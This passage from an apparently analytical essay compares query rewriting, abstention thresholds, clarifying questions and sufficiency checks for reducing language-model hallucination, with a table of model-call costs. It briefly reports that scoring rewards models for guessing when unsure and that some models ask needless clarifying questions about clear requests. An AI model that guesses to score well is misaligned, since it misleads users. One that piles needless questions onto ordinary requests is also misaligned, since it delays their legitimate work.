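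A better query can raise the model's confidence, but it doesn't change what the model should do when it is still unsure. Suppose rewriting raises confidence from 30% to 50% on each of 100 questions, and the confidence is accurate. A model that always answers would then get 50 wrong instead of 70. But a user who wanted answers only above 75% confidence would want the model to abstain on all 100, both before and after the rewrite. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about search, noting that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

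Many of the rewriters described earlier were trained with similar rewards. Ordinary scoring also gives no credit for clarifying questions, which may help explain why Su and Cardie saw so few.

Some gaps in knowledge arise before any of this training, and rewording can't fill them. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so it has to have seen it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

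Their argument for changing the scoring is mathematical, and they did not train a model under the new rules to see if it hallucinated less. But Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test shows that models can abstain more.

A confidence threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Simhi and colleagues report rates of 9% to 43% for errors that models made with high certainty even though they could answer correctly. A threshold would miss these errors. Rewording might help with some of them, because the model has the fact.

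### Rewriting as a way to choose the next step

Supporters of rewriting could reply that a rewriter can do more than change words. Because it processes the question first, it is well placed to detect a problem and select the system's next step. Ma and colleagues' rewriter already did this to a limited extent by determining whether to search.

The placeholders that Cho and colleagues' rewriter inserts for missing details could serve a similar purpose by prompting the system to ask the user for them. For the question about the musician, a rewriter could send two searches, "Did a musician develop neural networks?" and "Who developed neural networks?" The results would give the answering model evidence against the premise.

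Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system that rewrites a search when evidence is missing. A program checks the retrieved text and a draft answer against the question. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies, and the first search finds nothing about allergies. The checking program reports the gap, and the rewriter writes a new search for "rashes". The report of what the last search missed gives this rewriter much more information than the grammar of the question would.

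The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval on factuality tests. But the system also plans its searches and splits up questions, and Rashtchian and Juan don't report how much the sufficiency check or the rewriter contributed. They also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the results don't show what happens when none of the collections contains the information.

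These uses of rewriting all depend on detecting the problem correctly. Several models in Su and Cardie's test would have asked needless questions about clear requests, and Gemini 3 Flash would have disputed many true premises. When detection works, the benefit comes mostly from the search or the user's reply, and QueryBandits can neither search nor ask the user.

### Extra calls and delay

The table compares the number of times each method calls a language model to answer one question.

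| Method | Model calls | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | None |
| Tell the model to abstain if unsure | 1 | A slightly longer prompt |
| QueryBandits | 3: tag, rewrite, answer | A fourth call to judge the answer while learning |
| Clarifying question | 2: ask, answer | Waiting for the user |
| Premise check | 3 or more: list, check, answer | A search, if the check uses documents |
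| Sufficiency check | 2 or more: check, answer | A search, and reading the documents twice |
| Repeated self-assessment | At least 25 | None |

Joren and colleagues used the method in the last row to estimate the confidence of openly available models. The model answers 20 times and then judges five times whether an answer is right. They considered this too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for two possible answers, each with a probability, in a single reply.

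QueryBandits uses a reported mean of 688 tokens per question. Joren and colleagues supplied up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text per question, so a sufficiency check can require reading several times as many tokens as QueryBandits uses in total. Their smaller checking model had to read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, so the check alone could take up to four calls.

Token counts don't measure how long the user waits. QueryBandits must make its three calls one after another because each depends on the last. A clarifying question may need less computation, but the user has to read it and reply. Rashtchian and Juan report that searching four collections took about as long as searching one, within 3% on average, but they don't compare either with standard retrieval.

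Developers can limit these drawbacks by using the slower methods only when they are likely to help. A system could check only after a search whether it has enough information to answer, and ask the user only when a name or date is missing.
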